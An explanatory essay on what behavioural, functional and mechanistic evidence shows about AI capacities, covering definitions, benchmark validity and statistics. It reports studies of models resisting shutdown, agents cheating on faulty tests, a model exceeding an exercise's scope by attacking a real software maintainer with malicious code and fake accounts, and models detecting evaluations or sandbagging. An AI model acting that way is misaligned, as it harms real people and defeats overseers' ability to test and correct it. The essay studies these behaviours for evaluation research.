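# What behavioural, functional and mechanistic evidence can establish about the capacities of AI systems

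## What is claimed when an AI system is said to have a capacity?

A capacity of an AI system, also called a capability, is something the system can do reliably and not by coincidence under suitable conditions. Researchers have attributed many capacities to current systems, including adding numbers, writing software, tracking what a character in a story believes, reporting on their own internal states and deceiving people. Developers and regulators act on these attributions, for instance when a company decides whether a new system is safe to release.

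Claims that an AI system has a capacity rest on different kinds of evidence. Some researchers score the system's answers on a test. Others break a task into simpler steps and ask which of them the system can perform. Others examine the system's internals, either reading the numbers it computes while it works or changing those numbers and measuring the effect on its answer. Two people can agree on every result and still disagree about what the system can do, partly because few evaluators define "can".

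### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the systems at issue have a language model at their core. This is an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numerical weights adjusted gradually in training, rather than on rules written by a programmer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the standard design, the transformer. Software called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which rewrites them. Within a layer, components called attention heads operate in parallel to move information between tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, a head might carry information about "class" to the position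 of "it". The numbers that the network computes at a layer are its activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same.

After the last layer the network assigns a score $z_i$ to every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top-scoring tokens. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, then the network runs again on the longer text.

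Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and code. The result, a base model, continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Further training on example conversations and human rankings of answers makes it into a chatbot. The objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system cannot reason or add because it only predicts tokens. To find out whether a trained model can add, someone has to study the model itself. Anyone who has the weights can record any activation, overwrite it, or replace it with one from another run.

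### What an account of capacities has to handle

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) proposed that, roughly, a model has the capacity to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This adapts a conditional analysis of human ability that goes back to G. E. Moore in the early twentieth century. Their account does not require models to be agents, just as people say that a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture without crediting it with intentions.

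Before testing whether a model can add two-digit numbers, an evaluator has to decide what counts as adding. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an operationalisation construct. It specifies queries, which are occasions for showing the capacity, and a success condition for each. For addition, a query is a pair such as (23, 34), and the model succeeds if its output matches the sum. A benchmark turns one such construct into a fixed dataset and a score. If the construct lacks construct validity, meaning that it fits the capacity badly, a high score is not evidence of the capacity.

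The evaluator also has to choose background conditions, meaning everything about the test situation apart from the model and the query. To test addition, for example, a prompting strategy has to turn a pair of numbers into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?", and a different wording may produce a different answer. Harding and Sharadin also count the tokenizer, the temperature and the sampling procedure as background conditions.

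If an evaluator asks only one question, a correct answer may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If "57" is one token in a vocabulary of 100,000, UNIFORM will answer 23 + 34 correctly about once in 100,000 attempts, but nobody would say that it can add. Having a capacity therefore requires reliability, or success across a range of queries. How much reliability is enough depends on the capacity, and a handful of successes at producing hate speech may already be a concern.

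Failures can also mislead, because a system can fail at a task it has the capacity to do. Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room but still has the ability. Cognitive scientists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) mention base models that cannot answer a test in the required format but may still show the competence in the probabilities they assign to the possible completions. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) use "auxiliary oversight" for missing a competence because some side factor interfered, and "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a model's way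 of solving a task because humans solve it differently.

Reliability and the competence–performance distinction together suggest a simple definition: a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with something like this. Under this definition, one suitable set of conditions is enough to show that a model has a capacity, but showing that it lacks the capacity requires ruling out every set. This matters for safety, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accordingly describes absence as particularly hard to ensure.

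But the simple definition also counts coincidental successes. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57. The answer is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add, because the model has only repeated a number on request. An evaluator could make this a prompting strategy by writing the correct sum into every prompt. The model would then score perfectly across all pairs of numbers, and by the simple definition it could add. Real cases are less blatant. Harding and Sharadin cite the discovery by Kıcıman and colleagues that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning, so its correct answers there could be recall. Harding and Sharadin's third requirement, non-coincidence, is that an account must explain why such successes do not count and give evaluators a way to spot them.

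### What "trying" means for a language model

Harding and Sharadin meet this requirement by adding a condition. On their full definition, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across queries when the best explanation of its output is its being directed at X. "Trying" is shorthand for the clause about the best explanation and does not imply a will or an intention.

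To find out whether an output is directed at X, they propose a test that uses inputs and outputs alone. The evaluator makes small changes to the input and checks two things. The output should change when the change is relevant to X, and it should stay the same when the change is irrelevant. For a model that is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should leave it at 57. The model under orders to say 57 fails the first check, since it says 57 for 24 + 34 as well. Harding and Sharadin also consider a model told to output a random number between 50 and 60, which happens to say 57. That model fails the second check, because swapping "plus" for the plus sign is likely to produce a different number. (Likely, but not certain: a random choice among eleven integers repeats itself about one time in eleven, so one rewording is not enough.)

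The evaluator can also test the rival explanation directly by changing the 57 in the instruction. If the model is repeating a number on request, its reply should change too.

The test does not require a correct answer, which keeps the definition from being circular. A model that outputs 58 for 23 + 34 under every rewording, and changes its answer when the numbers change, is trying to add even though it gets the sum wrong.

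The evaluation procedure follows from the definition. The evaluator fixes a test for trying in advance, runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, and discards the outputs that fail the test. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries under some set of conditions, it has the capacity. Discarding outputs can make the result misleading. If a model refuses 990 requests out of 1,000 and succeeds on the other ten, it has succeeded every time it tried, but it tried only ten times, and those ten requests may be unusually easy. Harding and Sharadin accept that the result is less trustworthy when the model tries on fewer queries, and suggest looking at its internal states in such cases.

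The main benefit of the account, in practice, is that it splits a test score in two. If success by accident is rare, then roughly

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{try}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{try})$$

A model could score 10% on a task by always attempting it and succeeding one time in ten, or by attempting it one time in ten and always succeeding. The difference is large, and it matters especially if the task is writing malware. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction between attempting and succeeding to interpret common techniques. Putting worked examples in the prompt mostly gets a model to attempt the intended task, while prompting it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, makes harmful attempts rarer but in most cases doesn't change how often attempts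 succeed. That would explain why a clever prompt can often bring back behaviour that training had seemed to remove.

Harding and Sharadin describe the test's limits. It cannot distinguish two capacities that produce the same outputs in every condition, and some philosophers think genuine understanding and mere sensitivity to word statistics might be such a pair. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, which leaves almost no irrelevant changes for the second check to use. And no set of outputs determines a single best explanation of them. For these reasons, the definition allows evidence from inside the model, although the proposed test does not use any.

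A more basic objection concerns models that cannot try. Suppose developers trained a model so that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. The training seems to have removed the capacity. Yet it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, in which case the definition implies that it still has the capacity. Philosophers have raised the same objection to the conditional analysis of human ability since the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin respond with a revised definition that Mandelkern and colleagues developed for the human case. On this definition, a model can do X if some action is practically available to it and it would typically do X if it tried that action. For a language model, they measure practical availability by the probability of the output strings that would count as the action.

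The repair handles the case, but it makes availability a matter of degree, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Someone then has to decide how improbable an action must be before it stops counting as available. This hardly matters for existing models, which are imperfectly trained, since their harmful outputs are not that improbable under the right prompt. But because availability comes in degrees, a report that a model has a dangerous capacity is incomplete unless it includes an estimate of how often, and under what conditions, the model tries to exercise it.

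Some evaluators use Harding and Sharadin's definition, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts both it and the distinction between competence and performance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines a capability as behaviour whose average score, over a distribution of queries and prompts, stays well above a baseline and changes little when the wording changes slightly. Unlike Harding and Sharadin's, this definition does not mention trying. A model that refuses almost every request would fall below the baseline, even if a special prompt could bring out the behaviour. The paper uses a separate term, "latent", for what prompting or steering can elicit without further training. Harding and Sharadin would say that this model has the capacity. The two sides need not disagree about the facts of the model, so it helps to ask for the definition before arguing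 about the claim.

Measurement theory offers another option. *Position* (2025), which calls for grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, discusses models from educational testing that treat a capability as a list of skills, each mastered or not. For example, the question 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker with every skill that item $i$ requires answers it correctly with probability $1 - s_i$, and one who lacks any of them answers correctly with probability $g_i$. Here $s_i$ is the rate of slips (competence without performance) and $g_i$ is the rate of lucky guesses (performance without competence). If the list of skills is right, these parameters quantify the two errors that worried Harding and Sharadin.

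### Which system has the capacity

All of these definitions take a system as given, but it is often unclear which system a claim is about. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights alone, that is, the function that turns tokens into scores. They admit this is largely a convention. In general, they hold that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations can count as part of the model, and whatever evaluators vary is a background condition. They think it makes more sense to speak of a new model when the surrounding software becomes elaborate enough.

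The software around a language model, usually called scaffolding or a harness, now writes prompts, calls external tools, stores notes and feeds results back to the model in a loop. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. They report a case in which adding steps for reasoning and verification, without changing the model itself, turned failed coordination in the cooperative card game Hanabi into reasonable play.

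*Beyond the Model* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which systems repair real software problems. With a small harness, mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 64.93% and Claude 4 Opus 67.60%. With another harness, listed as "Tools", their scores were 10.40, 7.47 and 5.60 percentage points higher. Claude 4 Sonnet in the second harness (72.40%) therefore beat Claude 4 Opus in the first, so a comparison that ignored the harness could have ranked the two models in the wrong order. The benefit of a complex harness generally shrank as models became more capable, though unevenly in some model families, so subtracting a constant would not correct for it.

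Additions can also remove capacities. Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. The filtered system cannot produce harmful text for anyone, but the underlying model retains the capacity and would show it if someone removed the filter or stole the weights. Claims about what a model can do also differ from claims about what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that cannot create it itself, and a regulator may well care more about what the programmers can do.

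### Kinds of evidence

Once the capacity and the system are fixed, we need to decide what would count as evidence. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate the possibilities with a classic test from child psychology. Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is away somebody moves it to a green one. The model is asked where Maxi will look for it. If it answers "the blue cupboard", it passes, and this is behavioural evidence that it tracks beliefs. A researcher might also find that the model's activations encode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. This is representational evidence, but the model might never use the information. Finally, the researcher might change the encoded belief from blue to green. If the model then answers "the green cupboard", the encoded belief probably contributes to the answer, and the evidence is mechanistic.

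*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) critiques research on deception and other human-like misbehaviour in AI systems. It divides the evidence differently, by the claim that each result allows a researcher to make.

| Level | Gupta and colleagues | Van Duijn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First | Behavioural: in a given setting, under a given evaluator, a behaviour occurs at some rate | Behavioural: test results, treating the model as a black box |
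| Second | Functional: in a plausible deployment, the behaviour consistently causes a safety-relevant effect | Representational: the model's activations encode certain information |
| Third | Causal-mechanistic: interventions support a specific cause of the behaviour | Mechanistic: interventions show that the model uses the encoded information |

The second levels of the two schemes do not overlap. Gupta and colleagues count a study showing that a chatbot's answers leave people with false beliefs as functional evidence, but the textbook has no separate level for such a study. The textbook does have a level for reading a belief from activations. Gupta and colleagues' scheme has no level for this, since a correlation between internal states and behaviour is not enough for its third level.

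The third level is broader in Gupta and colleagues' scheme than in the textbook's. They allow the cause to be a prompt condition, a training signal or a scaffold, as well as something inside the model. Suppose a model resists being shut down, and a researcher shows, by carefully rewording the instructions, that an ambiguous one was responsible. This can be causal-mechanistic evidence under their scheme, but in the textbook, changing a test's wording is still work at the behavioural level. The following sections use "mechanistic evidence" in the narrower sense, which requires an intervention on the model's internals.

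The word "functional" causes the most confusion here because it has several meanings. Gupta and colleagues use it for a behaviour's downstream effects on users or the world. In the philosophy of science, functional analysis explains a capacity by breaking it into simpler sub-capacities and describing how they are organised. Van Duijn and colleagues use the word in two other senses. "Functional competence" is skill in using language, as opposed to mastery of its forms. A "functional" theory of mind is shown by how a model acts on its predictions about other people, as opposed to how it states them. From here on, "functional analysis" refers only to the breakdown into sub-capacities, and "downstream-effect evidence" refers to Gupta and colleagues' second level.

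## What does passing or failing a behavioural test show?

A behavioural test yields a rate, which supports the first-level claim in the scheme of Gupta and colleagues, that behaviour $B$ occurs at rate $p$ under setting $S$ and evaluator $E$. The setting includes all the background conditions, and the evaluator is whatever determines whether an output counts as $B$, such as an answer key, a person or another language model. "This model can add" and "this model deceives people" are both stronger claims. Inferring either from a rate requires ruling out other explanations for the rate, some of which have little to do with the model.

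### What the numbers settle

Suppose a model answers 20 questions with two options each and gets 15 right. A system that picked at random would do at least this well with probability

$$P(X \ge 15) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.02$$

So random guessing is a poor explanation of the score. But 0.02 is the probability of getting a score this high by guessing, not the probability that the model was guessing, which also depends on how plausible guessing was beforehand. The model's accuracy is also very uncertain, since a 95% confidence interval for its underlying success rate runs from about 51% to 91%. At the low end of that range, the model would be barely better than chance.

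The calculation assumes that the evaluator fixed the test in advance. If the evaluator tries 20 wordings of the prompt on a guessing model and reports the best score, it will be 15 or higher about a third of the time (treating the runs as independent). The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but twenty questions made by rewording five stories are closer to a sample of five. And if "A" is the right answer to 15 of the questions, a model that always answers "A", whatever the question, will score 15.

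Now suppose that an evaluator looks for a harmful behaviour in 300 trials and never sees it. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time solves

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If a behaviour never appears in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 1%. (For zero events in $n$ trials, the bound is approximately $3/n$.) A behaviour with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 22% chance of not appearing in 300 trials, yet it would occur 5,000 times a day in a system that handles a million requests a day. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an occurrence. However many trials are run, the bound only holds for the kind of prompt that the evaluator sampled.

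Both calculations concern only how often something happens, not why the model answered as it did or whether the questions measure the capacity.

### Whether the test measures the capacity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how benchmark designers handle construct validity. Their 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at six leading conferences, up to 2024. They separated each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The inference from score to capacity can fail if the task represents the phenomenon poorly or the metric is a poor measure of success at the task.

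Most of the articles (78.2%) defined the phenomenon, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from easily available datasets, which can bias a test in ways that are hard to see. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from an exam that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions does not predict how it will handle larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers read the same article, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate, but the 16.0% figure would be worryingly low even if it were off by a wide margin.

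The evaluator can distort a result as much as the questions do. An answer key is enough for arithmetic, but someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful or deceptive, and researchers often give this job to another language model. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the choice of judge matters in research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also misbehaves on unrelated questions. They scored the same outputs repeatedly, changing the version of the judge, the way they combined its scores, and whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned. When they used single scores from the judge, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and how they treated scores on the threshold. Two studies could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of three for the same behaviour.

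Agreement with human labels is only limited evidence that a judge is accurate, because a person and a judge can easily agree on a label even when the prompt doesn't contain enough information to support it. DeceptionBench, a benchmark for deception, reports 97.1% agreement with human labels, but Gupta and colleagues audited it and found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to tell whether a statement was false.

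A rate also needs a baseline. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on harmless but odd material. They counted 5.88% of its coherent replies as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on scatological text. So if a study fine-tunes a model on harmful data and finds a rate of 6%, almost none of that can be attributed to the harm in the data, because any unusual training might have had the same effect. A rate of 40% would be much harder to explain this way. Because rates vary so much with the judge, the comparison only works if the same judge scores both models, so subtracting 5.88 points from a figure in another paper would be meaningless.

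### Other explanations of a pass

Psychologists ran into this problem with animals. In a post for the Kinds of Intelligence research programme, Voudouris retells an 1892 story by George Romanes about a cat that opened a door by hanging from the handle, pressing the latch with a paw and pushing against the doorpost with its hind legs. The cat may have understood the mechanism, copied people, or learned the movements by trial and error. Changing the door would help to decide between these explanations, whereas watching the cat open the same door again would not. A cat that understands latches should cope with a slightly different one, and a cat that has learned to respond to the door's colour should fail when somebody repaints it.

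The same method works for language models. An evaluator asks what besides the capacity could have produced the success, then looks for a change to the test that would give different results depending on which explanation is correct.

A model may pass a test from memory if it saw the questions in training, as GPT-4 apparently had with the causal reasoning dataset mentioned earlier. The risk is common, since 38.2% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues reuse material from older benchmarks or human exams. To check for memorisation, the evaluator can write new questions after the model's training cutoff, or keep the structure of the old ones and change the names and numbers. A model with the capacity should do about as well as before, while one that relied on recall should do much worse. Scores may also fall because the new questions are harder, so the evaluator should give both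 sets to people, or to models that have seen neither.

A surface heuristic is a rule that happens to give the right answer without using the capacity, such as picking the option that shares the most words with the question. New questions of the same kind will not expose it, because the rule works on those too. The evaluator has to write questions on which the rule and the capacity lead to different answers. Voudouris describes two changes to a false-belief test that several language models had passed. Adding irrelevant white space to the prompt could change the models' answers. Making a mislabelled bag transparent, so that a character could see what was in it, should have changed their answers but didn't. This applies the relevant and irrelevant changes from Harding and Sharadin's test for trying to models that get the original question right. The models are old, but the same design can be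 used on newer ones.

Ambiguous instructions matter most when the behaviour under test is a bad one, because the test may in effect have asked for it. The dispute over shutdown resistance is an example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) managed to keep answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. A drive for self-preservation would explain this, but so could the instruction to finish the problems, which the models could not do if they were shut down.

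The obvious variation is to say which instruction wins. When Schlatter and colleagues told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. It took an instruction that shutdown had priority over literally any other to bring Grok 4 down to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then also told three models how to comply, namely by continuing to request the next task, and resistance disappeared. It stayed at zero when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. (Grok 4 was not one of the three.)

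These results make conflicting instructions the better explanation of most of the behaviour in this setting. They do not rule out a weak preference for staying on, since a clear instruction could outweigh it and the rate would still be zero. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, and that a single study of a single task supports few general conclusions. A model that resists shutdown in order to finish its task is still resisting, which is a reason to care about the behaviour whatever the explanation, but it isn't evidence for self-preservation.

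Role-play is another possible explanation, particularly in tests of deception. Gupta and colleagues point out that the benchmarks DeceptionBench and MASK measure deception through role-playing, which makes it hard to distinguish from following instructions. A model that is asked to play a dishonest salesman and then lies about a car is doing what the prompt requested. To separate the two, an evaluator could first check that the model answers a plain question correctly, then independently vary whether the prompt assigns a character and whether a false answer would help the model reach its goal. If the model gives false answers only when it is assigned a character, role-play is the likely explanation. If it gives them without a character, and only when they would help it reach its goal, role-play is a much less plausible explanation. Even when role-play explains a false answer, a user who believes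 it has still been misled.

### Experiments on prompts and settings

The shutdown studies found a cause of the models' behaviour by changing the instructions and measuring how often the behaviour occurred, without looking inside any model. As in other controlled experiments, if the experimenter changes only one thing about a prompt, a difference in that rate is an effect of the change.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used this reasoning in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that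 saw only honest work.

Some of the experiments isolate the effects of small changes to the text agents were given. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, and Vaid traced this to a sentence in their instructions saying that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did, so being in a team did not explain the cheating. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record showed as accepted, but only 68% copied the same cheat when the record also noted that an audit had later overturned the acceptance.

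Seeing a cheat might have this effect because the accepted label acts as permission, or because the record supplies a working method to an agent that had none. The label experiments support permission, since the agents could see the method either way. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, which permission doesn't explain well. Probably both contribute. Nearly all the evidence is about the agents' inputs and outputs. Vaid looked inside a model only once, with a probe on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. The probe gave a somewhat higher score for "cheating is permitted" when the cheat carried an accepted label (0.49, against 0.35 without labels), but the confidence intervals overlap.

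The results also show how much the rate of cheating depends on the setting. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Behaviour also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 3.5% on its rate of cheating in that condition.

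The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran a set of experiments prompted by a real incident. In July 2026 the institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

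Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas". This suggests an innocent explanation, that it took them for simulated characters in the exercise. If so, information that they were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this with replays. On long tasks, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

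The edits changed the model's answers. After about four of them, it stated more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. They did not change what it did. With all 16 edits in place, it still attacked in every sample. Only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" did the rate fall, to 3 samples out of 25. (That is 12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%.)

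So an honest mistake about the target can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues propose "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for calling the maintainer simulated, for example that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers' projects have one too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue. The evidence supports "motivated reasoning" well as a description of the outputs, but the replays were not designed to test whether some process inside the network favours convenient conclusions. The researchers also call their evidence about causes in training relatively indirect.

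The gap between answers and actions also depends on the wording of the question. In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three of them.

### Why a model with the capacity may fail

A failure can also have more than one explanation. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued for "species-fair" comparisons, in which differences in scores don't merely reflect differences in test conditions. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises the proposal in three steps: placing human-like limits on machines, placing machine-like limits on humans, and aligning the tasks with the species performing them.

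Millière and Rathkopf describe a misleading comparison between people and language models. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen repeated the test with a few worked examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The original success rates were accurate for the conditions tested, but they didn't compare capacities because those conditions differed.

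The format of a question can also hide a capacity. Hu and Frank tested whether models are sensitive to grammar in two ways. In one, they asked the model which sentence was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", with a reply of 1 or 2. In the other, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, without asking a question. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering the question requires the extra skill of judging grammar explicitly, and a speaker can follow a rule of grammar without having that skill.

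Limits on output matter because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It cannot solve many problems with sequential steps in one pass through its layers, but it can solve some of them if it writes out intermediate steps first. A test that demands an immediate answer, or allows too few tokens for reasoning, may measure the limit instead of the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf give an example from an experimental model that runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. Its task was to work out what was too big in a sentence about fitting glow sticks into mason jars. With the same question and weights, it favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

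All of these are failures of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. Better elicitation can mean worked examples, tools, a larger reasoning budget or a better harness. It can also mean trying many prompts, which brings back the problem of reporting the best of 20 scores. To avoid this, the evaluator should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another.

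Millière and Rathkopf also describe interference that no prompt will remove. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) and found that a network could form a general method while answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with it. The network kept scoring poorly on new sums until further training removed the memorised answers. Until then, behavioural tests would have missed the general method, which the researchers found by studying the network's internals.

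It can be unclear whether a task demand is extra or part of the capacity being tested. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter-string analogies: if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become? Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, so that familiar sequences would not help, and the models did worse. They concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which language models did badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf agree that counting could explain the gap. The dispute depends on whether someone who sees the analogy but miscounts the letters has failed at analogy. Most people would probably say not, and in that case the evaluator should test counting separately, or supply a tool for it, and see how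 much of the gap remains.

### When a failure is informative

Failing a test is some evidence that a model lacks a capacity when there is reason to think the test would have detected it. The most direct check is a positive control. If another model passes with the same prompt format and token limit, the test is at least passable under those conditions. Giving the same model an easier version also helps. If it adds two-digit numbers correctly in the required format but fails on ten-digit numbers, the format is not the cause. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring skills such as formatting and background knowledge separately, and allowing retries.

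The pattern of failures can be more useful than their number. Voudouris imagines a self-driving car tested on roads with different numbers of bends and different amounts of fog. If it fails more often with more bends but not with more fog, the evaluator has learned which ability is weak and can predict how the car will do on a new road. Evaluators can also vary a model's reasoning budget. If its score is still rising at the largest budget tried, its failures at that budget are weak evidence of a limit, but they are much stronger evidence if the score levelled off long before.

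It also matters whether the model tried. After the replays, Järviniemi and colleagues ran a larger evaluation of eight models in 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each model attempted to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise. When a model stopped before doing so, they looked for the reasons in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for stopping short |
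|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The identical scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 do not justify expecting the same behaviour from them. GPT-5.5 mostly cited reasons such as obstacles it had met or expected, so it might well attack where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of context, and the researchers think longer runs could have raised its attack rate. Stated reasons are only indicative, since a model's written reasoning may omit what produced its behaviour. Even so, they give reason not to interpret a score of zero as a refusal.

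### When the model detects the test

Every rate so far assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability evaluations, which test what models can do, from alignment evaluations, which have to determine whether models will misbehave when they have the opportunity. A model that recognises an alignment evaluation may behave well because of it. (It could also do badly on purpose in a capability evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging.)

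In the table above, Anthropic's later models have far lower rates than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues say that they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in only 2% of its runs, and the researchers found much higher awareness of being tested in the later models. The later models may be better behaved, or they may be better at noticing when they are being tested.

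Suspicion can also push a rate up, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate of 32% may be higher than it would be on the real internet. For this reason, the researchers left it out of the replays. GPT-5.6 Sol stated that its tool results were fabricated in 24% of its runs, and the other models did so in fewer than 10%.

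What a model writes is an imperfect guide to whether it noticed that it was being tested. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, although it had hardly mentioned the possibility while working. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question, but a model that doesn't mention a test in its reasoning may still have noticed it.

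This makes it hard to draw conclusions from clean results. In other tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 attempted it spontaneously. AISI declined to conclude that they never would, because the models might have recognised the evaluation and there were few scenarios. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model has written that its environment is simulated, because models sometimes write this when it is false. In July, for example, Mythos 5 wrote that a real maintainer was simulated.

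## What does functional analysis add to test results?

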